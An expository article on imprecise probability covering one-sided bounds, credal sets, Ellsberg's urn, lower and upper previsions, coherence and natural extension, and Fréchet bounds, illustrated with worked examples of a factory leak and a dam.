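# Imprecise probability and probability bounds: how bounded risk statements are made, combined and used, and whether AI catastrophe estimates should take that form

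## What it means to put a bound on a probability

Imprecise probability is a branch of probability theory for cases where nobody can defend a single number. Ordinary probability theory gives every event one figure between 0 and 1, called a *point probability*. Imprecise probability also allows weaker statements, which say only that a probability is at most some figure, at least some figure, or between two figures. Statisticians, engineers, economists and philosophers have used such statements, mostly where evidence is thin or experts disagree. Someone forecasting AI catastrophe, an outcome of AI development as bad as human extinction or permanent disempowerment, can likewise give either a single probability or only a bound.

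The statement "the probability is at most 5%" is a *one-sided bound*. It rules out 6% and 60% but allows 4.9%, one in a million and zero, and it doesn't indicate which of these is most accurate, so a reader who treats it as an estimate of 5% has added an assumption. Any such bound also limits the probability of the opposite event. If a dam has at most a 5% chance of failing this year, it has at least a 95% chance of holding. A second judgement might add a lower bound, for example that the chance of failure is at least 1%. The smallest and largest values that the available judgements or evidence allow are the event's *lower and upper probability*, here 1% and 5%. Without the second judgement, the lower probability would be 0.

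### Degrees of belief

The meaning of a probability bound depends on which sort of probability it limits. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, uses a courtroom example to distinguish physical from evidential probability. The physical probability that the defendant is guilty is already 0 or 1, since it depends on what the defendant did. The evidential probability depends on what the juror has heard, so it can rise and fall during the trial.

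Most risk statements about unrepeated events, like a juror's, express a *subjective probability*, which is a degree of belief written as a number. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring it through bets. A person names a fair price for a ticket that pays out if the event happens, before learning whether they will have to buy or sell the ticket at that price. Someone whose probability of rain is 0.2 would name $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. People with different information can name different prices without either being mistaken. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), a scientific opinion for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), accordingly describes uncertainty as "personal and temporal".

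*Aleatory* uncertainty comes from chance or variation, as with the next toss of a coin known to be fair. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as with the bias of a bent coin that nobody has tossed. More tosses reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty. A probability of one half for heads seems to fit both coins, even though an observer knows far more about the fair one. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), a review of statistical methods built on imprecise probability, objects to the assumption that one number can represent both kinds of uncertainty.

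Probabilities guide choices through *expected value*, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, gives the example of a bet that wins $50 if it rains and loses $4 otherwise. At a 20% chance of rain, its expected value is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 4, or $6.80. If the bettor can say only that the chance is between 5% and 20%, the expected value ranges from a loss of $1.30 to a gain of $6.80, so the bounds do not settle whether to take the bet.

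### Ellsberg's urn

Those figures for rain were arbitrary. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, studied situations where the evidence itself does not determine a probability. The best-known example is an urn with ninety balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random.

The chance of red is 1/3. The urn could hold anywhere from zero to sixty black balls, so the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the same goes for yellow. The chances of black and yellow must add up to 2/3, but the separate intervals for each colour leave this out. A fuller description is the set of all probability distributions compatible with what is known about the urn, called a *credal set*.

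Suppose an experimenter offers a choice between bets I and II, and then, separately, a choice between III and IV.

| Bet | Pays $100 if the ball is | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | $33.33 |
| II | black | $0 to $66.67 |
| III | red or yellow | $33.33 to $100 |
| IV | black or yellow | $66.67 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. No point probabilities can produce this pattern in someone who maximises expected value. Preferring I to II requires red to be more probable than black, but preferring IV to III requires black-or-yellow to be more probable than red-or-yellow, and so black to be more probable than red, since yellow is in both. Ellsberg concluded that nobody could infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even approximately, but he found the behaviour "deliberate and orderly". The choices make sense if probabilities are intervals, because both times the person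 takes the bet whose odds they know.

There is dispute over how much the example shows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the pattern is robust among many experimental subjects, though some experiments suggest that it is rarer than people usually assume. Al-Najjar and Weinstein have proposed that subjects are applying a habit from ordinary life, where anyone who offers a bet probably has some advantage. A precise Bayesian, who holds that rational belief always takes the form of point probabilities, can accept that people choose this way and still call the choices a mistake. With no reason to favour black over yellow, this Bayesian gives each a probability of 1/3.

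### The complaint about decimals and the reply

Most questions have nothing like the urn's known number of balls. In *The Dispositional Account of Credence*, the philosopher Anna Mahtani asks for the reader's credence (degree of belief) that her neighbour has at least one tin of sardines in the cupboard. A person might refuse to go below 0.1 or above 0.8, but it is hard to see what could make the credence exactly 0.356 rather than 0.357. Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, makes the same point with the example of a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847.

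The complaint goes beyond human limitations. Elga, who rejects the conclusion, illustrates the stronger version with a stranger who pulls from a bag a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste. Even an observer with unlimited computing power would seem to have no basis for giving toothpaste a 54% chance of coming next rather than 18%, because the evidence is too unspecific.

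The precise Bayesian replies that people have to act, and that their choices commit them to numbers even if they don't state them. Someone who would pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 if there are sardines, but would refuse to pay $40, acts as if the probability were between 0.3 and 0.4. Offering prices in between narrows the range, and de Finetti's procedure requires the person to name a single betting rate. On this view, people who can't name the number beforehand know their own beliefs imperfectly, and we shouldn't expect to measure a belief more exactly than a physicist measures a length.

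Elga also argues that interval probabilities can permit inconsistent choices. Suppose bet A loses $10 if a claim H is true and wins $15 if it is false, while bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. A person hears about both in advance and is then offered one after the other. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is foolish whatever one thinks of H. Someone with a point probability will want at least one of the bets, since A is attractive whenever the probability is below 60% and B whenever it is above 40%. For someone whose probability for H is the interval from 10% to 80%, neither bet is clearly good, and many proposed rules for choosing with intervals would let that person refuse both. One could always bet by the midpoint, 45%, but that would value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, which brings back the unexplained precision of a point probability.

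The reply that people will name a number under pressure is the weaker of the two, because it does not show that their evidence supported the number. Mahtani notes that the same person might as easily have said 0.357 on the same evidence, without being irrational. Elga's bets are harder to dismiss, because they show that someone without a point probability still has to explain how their separate choices should fit together. Bradley and Steele (2014) answer in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that his assumptions about rationality are too strong, and that reasonable sequences of choices are possible without sharp probabilities. Elga's argument is also aimed at beliefs that have no precise value, so someone who fully accepts it may still report only "at most 5%" because they lack the time to work out a more precise figure.

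### Three readings of a bound

That modest use is a *partial report* of a precise probability. EFSA's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* explicitly interprets an expert's "less than 5%" this way, to mean that the probability would fall between 0% and 5% if the expert took more time to specify it precisely. The statistician I. J. Good pictured a black box with a precise probability inside, whose owner sees only outputs such as "X is more likely than Y". In a closely related interpretation, the precise probability is in the world rather than in the mind. *Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities* (2026) introduces lower probabilities in this way, as limited information about a true but unknown probability.

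A bound may also be a *full report* of a belief that has no precise value. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, complained that Bayesians kept mistaking this position for the black box view. He used "imprecise" for a sharp belief that someone has measured badly, and "indeterminate" for a belief that is not sharp at all. Later writers use "imprecise" for both. In an indeterminate state, every distribution in the credal set is permissible for working out expected values, and no single one is correct. Levi wrote that a refusal to go further may come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that any definite number would be arbitrary.

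The two readings have different implications for the urn bets. If the interval for black is a partial report, the person has one real probability for black, known or not, and anyone who picks bet I over bet II ought to pick III over IV. If it is a full report, each of the four bets is the best in its pair under some permissible distribution, so the person may choose I and IV without inconsistency. More thought should narrow a partial report, but a full report may stay just as wide until new evidence arrives because, as Weirich puts it, reflection cannot make up for a lack of information.

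A bound can also describe a *spread of opinion*. "At most 5%" can mean that each member of a panel holds a point probability and the highest is 5%. *Risks for animal and human health*, EFSA's opinion on a group of industrial contaminants called polychlorinated naphthalenes, preserves this kind of spread. The assessors repeated their calculation for every combination of judgements from three exposure experts and three toxicologists, because they counted the differences between experts as part of the scientific uncertainty.

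Averaging experts' probabilities is simpler than reporting their spread, but an average can misstate what the experts agree on. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example in which one expert assigns 1/3 to each of two events, another assigns 2/3 to each, and both consider the events independent. Their probabilities that both events happen are 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18. But the averaged probability of each event alone is 1/2, so independence would require 1/4. The averages therefore make the events dependent, even though both experts consider them independent. Reporting the spread avoids this problem, but a spread measures disagreement, which is a poor guide to ignorance. If five experts all say 3%, there is no spread, however little any of them knows, and adding a dissenter widens the range without any new evidence about the hazard.

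### Confidence intervals and distributions over probabilities

A 95% confidence interval is easy to confuse with these ranges. Its 95% describes the procedure that produces the interval, which would capture the true value 95% of the time over many repeated samples. Suppose a pump starts correctly in 59 tests out of 59. The usual 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is just under 5%, because a pump that failed 5% of the time would have only about a 4.8% chance of passing all 59 tests. As Benford and colleagues point out, such an interval covers only the uncertainty that shows up in the sampling scheme and the variability of the data. The limit therefore doesn't account for any difference between the test bench and the flooded basement where the pump will work.

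EFSA's guidance allows an assessor to adopt the result as a judgement, "I am 95% sure that the failure rate is below 5%", with an adjustment if the data leave something out. Here 5% is a limit on a quantity, the failure rate, and 95% is the probability that the limit holds. The same guidance discourages giving a range for a quantity without a probability, because, as EFSA's later *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* explains, such a range has no defined meaning. "The probability that this pump fails tomorrow is at most 5%" avoids this problem because it is already a statement of probability.

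A *second-order distribution* assigns probabilities to probabilities. For a single bet, it gives the same answer as a point probability, even though it looks more cautious. In Ellsberg's urn, the number of black balls can be anything from 0 to 60. Someone who treats these 61 possibilities as equally likely expects 30 black balls on average, so they give black a probability of exactly 1/3 and should be indifferent between bets I and II. A credal set doesn't assign weights to its members, so it yields no average probability.

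The second-order distribution does affect learning. If every possible bias of the bent coin is treated as equally likely, the probability of heads starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one toss that lands heads. After a hundred tosses split evenly, one more head raises it only from 0.5 to about 0.505. Precise Bayesians call this resistance to change resilience, and use it to express how much evidence supports a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia accepts that resilience marks the difference between the two states of knowledge but denies that it can justify a preference for betting on the well-known coin. The width of an interval is also an imperfect measure of evidence, because two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other may leave a wide interval despite plenty of testimony.

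### From Boole to Walley

*Imprecise Probabilities for Treating Uncertainty*, a chapter on risk assessment, credits George Boole with laying the first theoretical foundation for bounding probabilities, in 1854. Boole was trying to join probability to logic, and he thought it "unphilosophical" to assume that the strength of an expectation could always be measured numerically.

John Maynard Keynes went further in his *Treatise on Probability* of 1921, holding that some pairs of probabilities cannot be ranked, so that neither is greater and they are not equal. He also distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the argument for it, which grows with every relevant piece of evidence, whether it supports the conclusion or counts against it. Keynes understood probabilities as logical relations between propositions, not strengths of belief, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's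 *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* leaves open whether he would have approved of the later theories.

Those theories began to take shape in the 1960s. In 1961 the statistician Cedric Smith extended de Finetti's approach to people who leave a gap between the odds they would accept for betting on an event and for betting against it. In 1967 Arthur Dempster derived upper and lower probabilities from evidence that points to a group of possibilities without singling one out, and Glenn Shafer developed this work into the theory of belief functions. Levi, whose motive was philosophical, argued from 1974 that sets of probabilities should represent the beliefs of ideally rational people, including those torn between conflicting views.

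Peter Walley brought much of this together in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), which established the term "imprecise probability". He built on de Finetti, Smith and the mathematician Peter Williams, and based the theory on the prices at which a person would buy or sell an uncertain reward, with rules to keep those prices consistent. A regular conference followed in 1999 and a learned society in 2002. People still disagree about whether the theory is needed. *Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay from January 2025, defends indeterminate beliefs against the view that one should always be able to say which of two outcomes is more likely.

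## Lower and upper previsions: from partial judgements to consistent bounds

Suppose a safety assessor is studying a factory leak that could cause severe harm, mild harm or no harm. She can't give a full probability distribution, but she will commit to three judgements: the probability of severe harm is at most 0.05, the probability of any harm is at most 0.3, and the probability of mild harm is at least 0.1. She needs to know whether these judgements are consistent, and what they imply about quantities she has not judged, such as the expected cost of the leak. Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig, in *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments*, trace both problems to Boole, who partly solved them. Peter Walley's theory solves them by treating each judgement as a commitment to buy or sell at certain prices.

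### Gambles and their prices

A *gamble* is an uncertain reward, represented by a function that gives each possible outcome a number, which may be negative. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, gives the example of Jack, a television contestant who draws a ball from an urn. He wins €10,000 if the ball is green, €5,000 if it is red and nothing if it is black. Suppose Jack knows only that the urn contains no black balls. He can safely pay up to €5,000 to play, but if he is cautious he won't pay more, because every ball might be red. If a rival offers to buy the prize after Jack has drawn a ball but before he looks at it, he should not sell for less than €10,000, because every ball might be green.

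A gamble's *lower prevision* is the highest price at which a person would buy it, and its *upper prevision* is the lowest price at which they would sell it. ("Prevision" was de Finetti's word for an expected value.) Strictly, both prices are limits. If Jack's lower prevision is €5,000, he will buy at any price below that, but the theory doesn't specify whether he will buy at exactly €5,000.

A ticket that pays $1 if some event happens, and nothing otherwise, is also a gamble. Its lower and upper previsions are the event's lower and upper probabilities. If the assessor judges that the probability of severe harm is at most 0.05, she is agreeing to sell a $1 ticket on it for any price above five cents. *A gentle introduction to imprecise probability models* explains that evidence for an event raises its lower probability, and evidence against it reduces its upper probability. A high upper probability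 may therefore mean only that nobody has found much evidence against the event.

Write L(f) for the lower prevision of a gamble f and U(f) for its upper prevision. Someone who sells f for a price μ ends up with μ − f. Someone who buys the opposite gamble, −f, for the price −μ ends up with exactly the same thing. The two transactions should therefore be acceptable on the same terms, which gives

U(f) = −L(−f).

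This relation is called *conjugacy*. For an event A it becomes U(A) = 1 − L(not A), so an upper bound of 5% on the probability that a dam fails is also a lower bound of 95% on the probability that it holds. Every result about lower previsions therefore has a counterpart for upper previsions.

The betting interpretation assumes that twice as much money is worth twice as much to the person. That is roughly true only for small stakes, so Miranda supposes that Jack has already won €50,000. For larger stakes, the rewards have to be in units of utility. The interpretation is also an idealisation. According to Vicig and Seidenfeld's *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (2011), de Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage agreed that nobody would accept every bet the theory demands. They saw the bets as a way to define the degrees of belief of someone who has thought a problem through.

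### Why the two prices can differ

De Finetti required one price for both buying and selling. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* explains, he in effect assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. Smith and, independently, Williams dropped that assumption, and Walley followed them. Wheeler, in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, describes a person who will pay at most 30 cents for a ticket worth €1 if an event happens, and will sell it for no less than 70 cents. Between those prices, the person need not do either. If the two prices are equal for every gamble, the theory reduces to de Finetti's.

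Jack's case shows why the assumption is doubtful. At a price of €7,000, his ignorance gives him a reason not to buy, since every ball might be red, and a reason not to sell, since every ball might be green.

De Finetti and Savage answered Smith in 1962 with an example. A seller offers 100 tickets that each pay €100 if an event A happens and 100 that each pay €100 if it does not. Each set has one ticket at every whole-euro price from €1 to €100. Someone whose probability for A is 0.63 buys the cheapest 63 tickets on A and the cheapest 37 against it. De Finetti and Savage assumed that someone with the interval from 0.53 to 0.73 would buy only the cheapest 53 and 27. That person ends up €90 worse off than the first buyer whether or not A happens.

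Vicig and Seidenfeld reply that this buyer is following the wrong rule. A buyer with a point probability can safely judge each ticket separately, but a buyer with an interval should compare whole bundles of tickets and never choose one bundle when another pays more in every outcome. A buyer who follows this rule can pick the same hundred tickets as the person with the point probability. The reply is convincing, but the theory still needs a separate rule for choosing among several gambles, which is the difficulty that Elga's pair of bets raised.

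De Finetti and Savage also read an interval as a partial report of a precise opinion. Similarly, someone who knows only a triangle's longest and shortest sides can put limits on its area, even though the area has one exact value.

### Avoiding sure loss, and coherence

Two prices give a person more freedom than one, but some combinations of prices are still irrational. Suppose Jack pays €5,000 for his original prize, and the host then offers him a second prize on the same draw, which pays €9,000 for black, €5,000 for red and nothing for green. If Jack buys it for €5,500, he has spent €10,500 on two prizes that together pay €10,000 if the ball is green or red and €9,000 if it is black, so he loses money whatever he draws.

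A set of prices *avoids sure loss* if no combination of purchases at those prices can do this. For any gambles f₁, …, fₙ that the person has priced, with repeats allowed, the total net gain

[f₁ − L(f₁)] + … + [fₙ − L(fₙ)]

must be zero or more in at least one outcome.

*Coherence* is a stricter requirement. The person's price for a gamble f₀ must also be as high as their other prices imply. In symbols, for every whole number m from 0 upwards, the quantity

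[f₁ − L(f₁)] + … + [fₙ − L(fₙ)] − m[f₀ − L(f₀)]

must be zero or more in at least one outcome. With m = 0 this is the rule against sure loss. Suppose the condition fails for some larger m. Then m copies of f₀, even at slightly more than the stated price, would leave the person better off in every outcome than a package of purchases they already accept. They should be willing to pay the higher price, so the stated price was not really their highest.

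If the person has prices for every gamble, coherence reduces to three axioms, which Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, sets out:

- L(f) is at least the smallest amount that f can pay. A gamble that always pays $3 or more is worth at least $3.
- L(cf) = cL(f) for any positive number c. Ten copies of a gamble are worth ten times as much as one, given the assumption about the value of money.
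- L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g). Someone who would buy f and would buy g should be willing to buy both for the combined price.

The last axiom is an inequality because risks can cancel. Wheeler's bettor will pay 30 cents for a ticket on the event and, by conjugacy, 30 cents for a ticket against it. Together the tickets are certain to pay €1, so the pair is worth €1, although the separate prices add up to only 60 cents. Replacing the inequality with an equation makes L an ordinary expected value.

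Coherence tests only whether judgements fit each other. Someone with no evidence who puts the probability of severe harm at no more than one in a million can still be coherent. So can someone who gives every uncertain event the range from 0 to 1. Miranda distinguishes this internal consistency from the external question of whether the judgements fit the evidence, and notes that Walley himself thought coherence might be too weak to capture everything rationality requires.

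### From prices to sets of probabilities

The *lower envelope theorem* connects these prices with credal sets, the sets of compatible distributions that describe cases like Ellsberg's urn. Lower previsions are coherent if and only if they are the lowest expected values of their gambles over a single set of probability distributions. The corresponding upper previsions are the highest expected values over the same set.

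One half of the theorem is easy to see. Suppose we price every gamble at its lowest expected value over any set of distributions. A gamble's expected value can't be less than its smallest payment, and it grows in proportion to the number of copies, so the axioms about minimum payments and multiple copies hold. The expected values of f and g in a sum must come from the same distribution, and the distribution that is worst for f may not be worst for g, so the lowest value of the sum is at least the sum of the two lowest values.

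The other half starts from coherent prices and finds the distributions. We collect every distribution under which none of the person's accepted purchases has a negative expected value. We must then show that the lowest expected value of f among these distributions equals the stated price rather than exceeding it. Because the prices are coherent, no combination of accepted purchases justifies paying slightly more than the stated price for f. Geometrically, buying f at this higher price is a point outside the region of acceptable gambles. Nau, in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*, names a separating-hyperplane theorem as the main tool for results of this kind. The theorem guarantees a flat boundary between the region and the point. The boundary's coefficients, rescaled to add up to 1, are a probability distribution. Under this distribution, no accepted purchase has a negative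 expected value, but the expected value of f is below the higher price. This works for every price above the stated one, so the stated price is the lowest expected value of f.

The same reasoning shows that bounds avoid sure loss exactly when their credal set is not empty, meaning that at least one distribution satisfies all of them. If such a distribution exists, every accepted purchase has an expected value of zero or more under it, so no combination of purchases can lose in every outcome. If none exists, the separating-hyperplane theorem implies that some combination does lose in every outcome.

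Many sets of distributions can produce the same prices. For example, adding a mixture of two distributions already in a set never changes the set's lowest expected values, because an average can't be lower than both figures it averages. Walley's one-to-one correspondence therefore pairs coherent lower previsions with sets that contain all such mixtures and their own boundaries.

Because of the theorem, people can use the same calculations whether they read a bound as a partial report or a full one.

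### Working out what the judgements imply

Suppose the leak would cost 100 if it caused severe harm, 10 if it caused mild harm and 0 otherwise. Write s, m and n for the probabilities of severe harm, mild harm and no harm. The expected loss is 100s + 10m. The assessor's judgements, together with the ordinary rules of probability, require that

- s ≤ 0.05
- s + m ≤ 0.3
- m ≥ 0.1
- s + m + n = 1, with none of the three below zero.

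The *natural extension* of her judgements to the expected loss is the tightest pair of bounds they imply. Finding these bounds means minimising and then maximising 100s + 10m subject to the conditions above. Each of these problems is a *linear programme*, because the quantity and the conditions are both linear. The allowed distributions form a four-sided region, and a linear quantity always reaches its smallest and largest values at corners.

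| Severe (s) | Mild (m) | No harm (n) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 7.5 |

The expected loss is therefore between 1 and 7.5. The table also gives bounds that the assessor never stated. The probability of mild harm is at most 0.3, and the probability of no harm is between 0.7 and 0.9.

The prices give the same answer without any unknown probabilities. An insurance policy that covers the full loss pays $100 for severe harm, $10 for mild harm and nothing otherwise. Ninety $1 tickets on severe harm and ten on harm of either kind pay the same amounts. The assessor would sell these tickets for $0.05 and $0.30 each, so she should be willing to provide the policy for 90 × $0.05 + 10 × $0.30 = $7.50. Ten tickets on mild harm never pay more than the policy, and she would pay $0.10 for each, so the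 policy is worth at least $1 to her.

Walley and colleagues call the calculation with tickets direct and the calculation with probabilities indirect, and describe them as dual forms of one problem. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) defines natural extension in the direct way, as the smallest set of gambles that contains every non-negative combination of the accepted gambles and every gamble that cannot lose.

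The tickets also show how much each judgement matters. The upper bound of 7.5 uses ninety tickets on severe harm and ten on any harm, so raising the ceiling on severe harm from 0.05 to 0.06 would raise the upper expected loss by 90 × 0.01, or 0.9. Lowering the floor on mild harm would not change the upper bound, which uses no tickets on mild harm alone.

Natural extension adds no judgements to those the assessor has made. Miranda points out that any narrower coherent range for the expected loss would require a further judgement. De Cooman (2022) calls this conservative inference in *Imprecision (not as a problem, but as part of the solution)*.

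Bounds can appear even when every judgement is precise. Walley and colleagues imagine a tournament in which teams X, Y and Z each play the other two. Someone assigns a precise probability to each of the 27 possible combinations of results. Some combinations leave teams level on points, so goals or a random draw decide the winner. The 27 probabilities therefore imply only that X wins with a probability between 0.325 and 0.53. The person then adds rough judgements about the five undecided combinations, for example that X's chance is between 0.25 and 0.75 in one of them, and between 0 and 1 in another where all three matches are draws. Even these rough judgements narrow X's chance of winning to between about 0.40 and 0.49.

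### Two faults in stated bounds

Suppose the assessor now adds that the probability of no harm is at most 0.6. The probability of harm of some kind must then be at least 0.4, but she has already said that it is at most 0.3. No distribution satisfies both statements, so her credal set is empty.

A trader who knows nothing about leaks could exploit this. The assessor is willing to sell a $1 ticket on harm for 31 cents and a $1 ticket on no harm for 61 cents. If the trader buys both, the assessor collects 92 cents and must pay out $1 on exactly one of them, so she is certain to lose 8 cents.

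Natural extension cannot fix judgements that leave the credal set empty. Miranda notes that the formula then gives every gamble an infinite buying price, so the assessor has to check for sure loss before calculating anything else. If her judgements incur sure loss, she must withdraw or loosen one of them, but the theory does not specify which.

The other fault is milder. Suppose an assessor puts the probability of severe harm at no more than 0.05, of mild harm at no more than 0.2, and of harm of either kind at no more than 0.4. Many distributions satisfy all three bounds, so there is no sure loss. But the first two bounds imply that the probability of harm of either kind can't exceed 0.05 + 0.2, or 0.25. In betting terms, the assessor would sell a ticket on severe harm for 5 cents and one on mild harm for 20 cents. Together these make a ticket on harm of either kind, so her lowest selling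 price for that ticket is 25 cents, not 40. The stated bounds are therefore incoherent, and natural extension corrects the 0.4 to 0.25.

The 0.4 is correct as an upper bound, since any value that is at most 0.25 is also at most 0.4. It is a mistake only if the assessor presented it as the tightest bound she could give.

Slack bounds are often harder to spot. Miranda (2025), in *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions*, gives an example with three outcomes whose lower probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, while each pair of outcomes has a lower probability of 0.6. The distribution 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 satisfies all these bounds. But if the first outcome had a probability of only 0.1, each of the others would need at least 0.5 to bring its pair with the first up to 0.6, and the total would be at least 1.1. The first outcome's lower probability should therefore be 0.2, not 0.1.

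### What a one-sided bound implies by itself

Suppose the only judgement about the leak is that severe harm has a probability of at most 0.05. Severe harm could then have any probability from 0 to 0.05, and mild harm could have any probability from 0 to 1.

The expected loss now lies between 0 and 14.5. The upper figure comes from a 5% chance of losing 100 and a 95% chance of losing 10, so it depends on the size of the loss in each outcome as well as the probability bound. If nobody could put a limit on the loss from severe harm, capping its probability at 5% would not limit the expected loss.

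A floor sets a minimum expected loss instead of a maximum. If the only judgement is that severe harm has a probability of at least 0.01, the expected loss is at least 1 but could be as high as 100. A ceiling on the probability of severe harm also applies to any more specific event, such as severe harm to a child, but not to broader events, while a floor applies to any broader event, such as harm of any kind, but not to more specific ones.

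### Why upper probabilities do not add

The probability of harm is the sum of the probabilities of severe and mild harm, but the upper probability of harm can be less than the sum of their upper probabilities. Under the first assessor's original judgements, the upper probability is 0.05 for severe harm and 0.3 for mild harm. These add up to 0.35, but she judged the probability of harm of either kind to be at most 0.3. The probability of mild harm can reach 0.3 only if the probability of severe harm is zero, so no single distribution gives both events their upper probabilities.

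For two events A and B that can't both happen, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a chain of inequalities:

U(A) + U(B) ≥ U(A or B) ≥ U(A) + L(B) ≥ L(A or B) ≥ L(A) + L(B).

With severe harm as A and mild harm as B, the five figures are 0.35, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.1. Adding upper probabilities therefore gives a safe but sometimes loose upper bound, and adding lower probabilities gives a safe lower bound.

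The same problem affects expected values. For the leak, multiplying each cost by its upper probability gives 100 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.3 = 8. This is higher than the correct upper expected cost of 7.5 because it combines the worst cases of two different distributions.

When someone gives an interval for each single outcome, a check for sure loss follows from the same point. Miranda's lecture states that the lower probabilities must add up to at most 1 and the upper probabilities to at least 1. For the leak, the totals are 0.8 and 1.25. Neither total has to equal 1, and scaling the upper probabilities down until they add up to 1 would create a precise distribution that the assessor never endorsed.

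### What intervals on events leave out

Reports often summarise a credal set by giving an interval for each event. This loses nothing from the assessor's original judgements, because each was a bound on the probability of an event, but other judgements don't have this form.

Walley's example is a football match that the home team can win, draw or lose. Someone judges that the team is at least as likely not to win as to win, that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and that a draw is at least as probable as a loss. These comparisons imply that the probability of a win is between 1/3 and 1/2, of a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and of a loss between 0 and 1/3. But the intervals also allow probabilities of 1/3 for a win and 1/2 for a draw, which contradicts the judgement that a win is at least as probable as a draw.

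The difference affects the value of bets. A gamble that gains 1 if the team wins and loses 1 if it draws has a lowest expected value of 0 under the original comparisons, but −1/6 under the intervals alone. Someone who has only the intervals may therefore turn down a bet that the original judgements show to be at least fair. The loss of information also affects what that person should believe after learning, for example, that the team did not lose.

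This can easily happen with a risk assessment. Suppose the assessor of the leak adds to her original judgements that mild harm is at least four times as probable as severe harm. Every event keeps the same probability interval. She is then offered a contract that pays her $40 if the harm is severe and costs her $10 if it is mild. Her new judgement implies that the contract's expected value is at most zero. The intervals alone would allow it to be as high as $1, if severe harm had probability 0.05 and mild harm 0.1.

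Precise probabilities of events fix the expected value of every gamble, but lower probabilities do not. According to *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008), there are generally infinitely many coherent ways to extend lower probabilities to all gambles. Wheeler illustrates this with two credal sets for a tossed soup can, which may land on its top, its side or its base. The sets agree on the probability interval for every event, but the upper prevision of a bet on one outcome against another is 0.45 under one set and 0.35 under the other.

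For this reason Walley's theory starts with gambles and treats the probabilities of events as a special case. The assessor's comparison becomes the statement that a gamble consisting of one ticket on mild harm minus four tickets on severe harm has a lower prevision of at least zero. This adds the condition m − 4s ≥ 0 to the linear programme. An assessor who wants others to reuse her work should therefore publish her judgements alongside the intervals.

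Lower previsions can't distinguish a strict preference between two gambles from a weak one, and they may not determine what to believe after an event whose lower probability was zero. Walley therefore favours a still more general model, which lists the gambles a person finds desirable. However, he considers lower previsions adequate for the great majority of applications where the value of each outcome is known.

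## Combining one-sided bounds when dependence is unknown

The assessor of the factory leak had to judge only the severity of the harm. Most risk assessments start from judgements about several quantities, such as how contaminated a food is and how much of it children eat. Assessors may have a bound for each quantity without knowing how the quantities are related. Two events are *independent* if learning that one has happened would not change the probability of the other. People often assume independence because it makes the arithmetic easy. According to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, methods that avoid the assumption go back to Boole, and the simplest ones rest on inequalities that the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet published in 1935 and 1951.

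### Bounds on "and" and "or"

Suppose that in any year a dam has a 0.1 probability of a severe flood and a 0.05 probability of a jammed spillway gate. Nobody knows whether floods make jams more likely. Write x for the probability that both happen in the same year. The four possible outcomes then have these probabilities:

- both: x
- flood only: 0.1 − x
- jam only: 0.05 − x
- neither: 0.85 + x

None of these can be negative, so x lies between 0 and 0.05. The probability that at least one of the two happens is 0.15 − x, which lies between 0.10 and 0.15. Every value of x in its range gives a valid distribution, so these intervals are the natural extension of the two separate probabilities.

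The same steps work for any events A and B with probabilities a and b. The outcome "neither" then has probability 1 − a − b + x, so x must also be at least a + b − 1. This gives Fréchet's inequalities:

- P(A and B) is at least a + b − 1 (or 0, if that is larger) and at most the smaller of a and b.
- P(A or B) is at least the larger of a and b, and at most a + b (or 1, if that is smaller).

Mathematicians also call the ceiling a + b Boole's inequality. Adding events one at a time extends it to any number of events, so the probability that at least one happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

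Assessors who have only upper bounds on a and b can substitute them into the formulas for the upper limits, because those limits never fall when a or b rises. The probability that at least one event happens is then at most the sum of the two bounds, and the probability that both happen is at most the smaller bound. Without lower bounds on a and b, the lower limits are zero.

In the dam example, not knowing how floods and jams depend on each other raises the ceiling only slightly for "or" but a great deal for "and". If they were independent, the probability of at least one would be 0.145, close to the ceiling of 0.15. The probability of both would be 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, a tenth of the ceiling of 0.05. The probability of both would reach that ceiling if the gate jammed only during floods.

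### Why conditional bounds multiply

The engineers could ask a different question about the gate: how likely is it to jam *if* there is a severe flood? This is a conditional probability, written P(jam | flood), and the probability of both events is always

P(flood and jam) = P(flood) × P(jam | flood).

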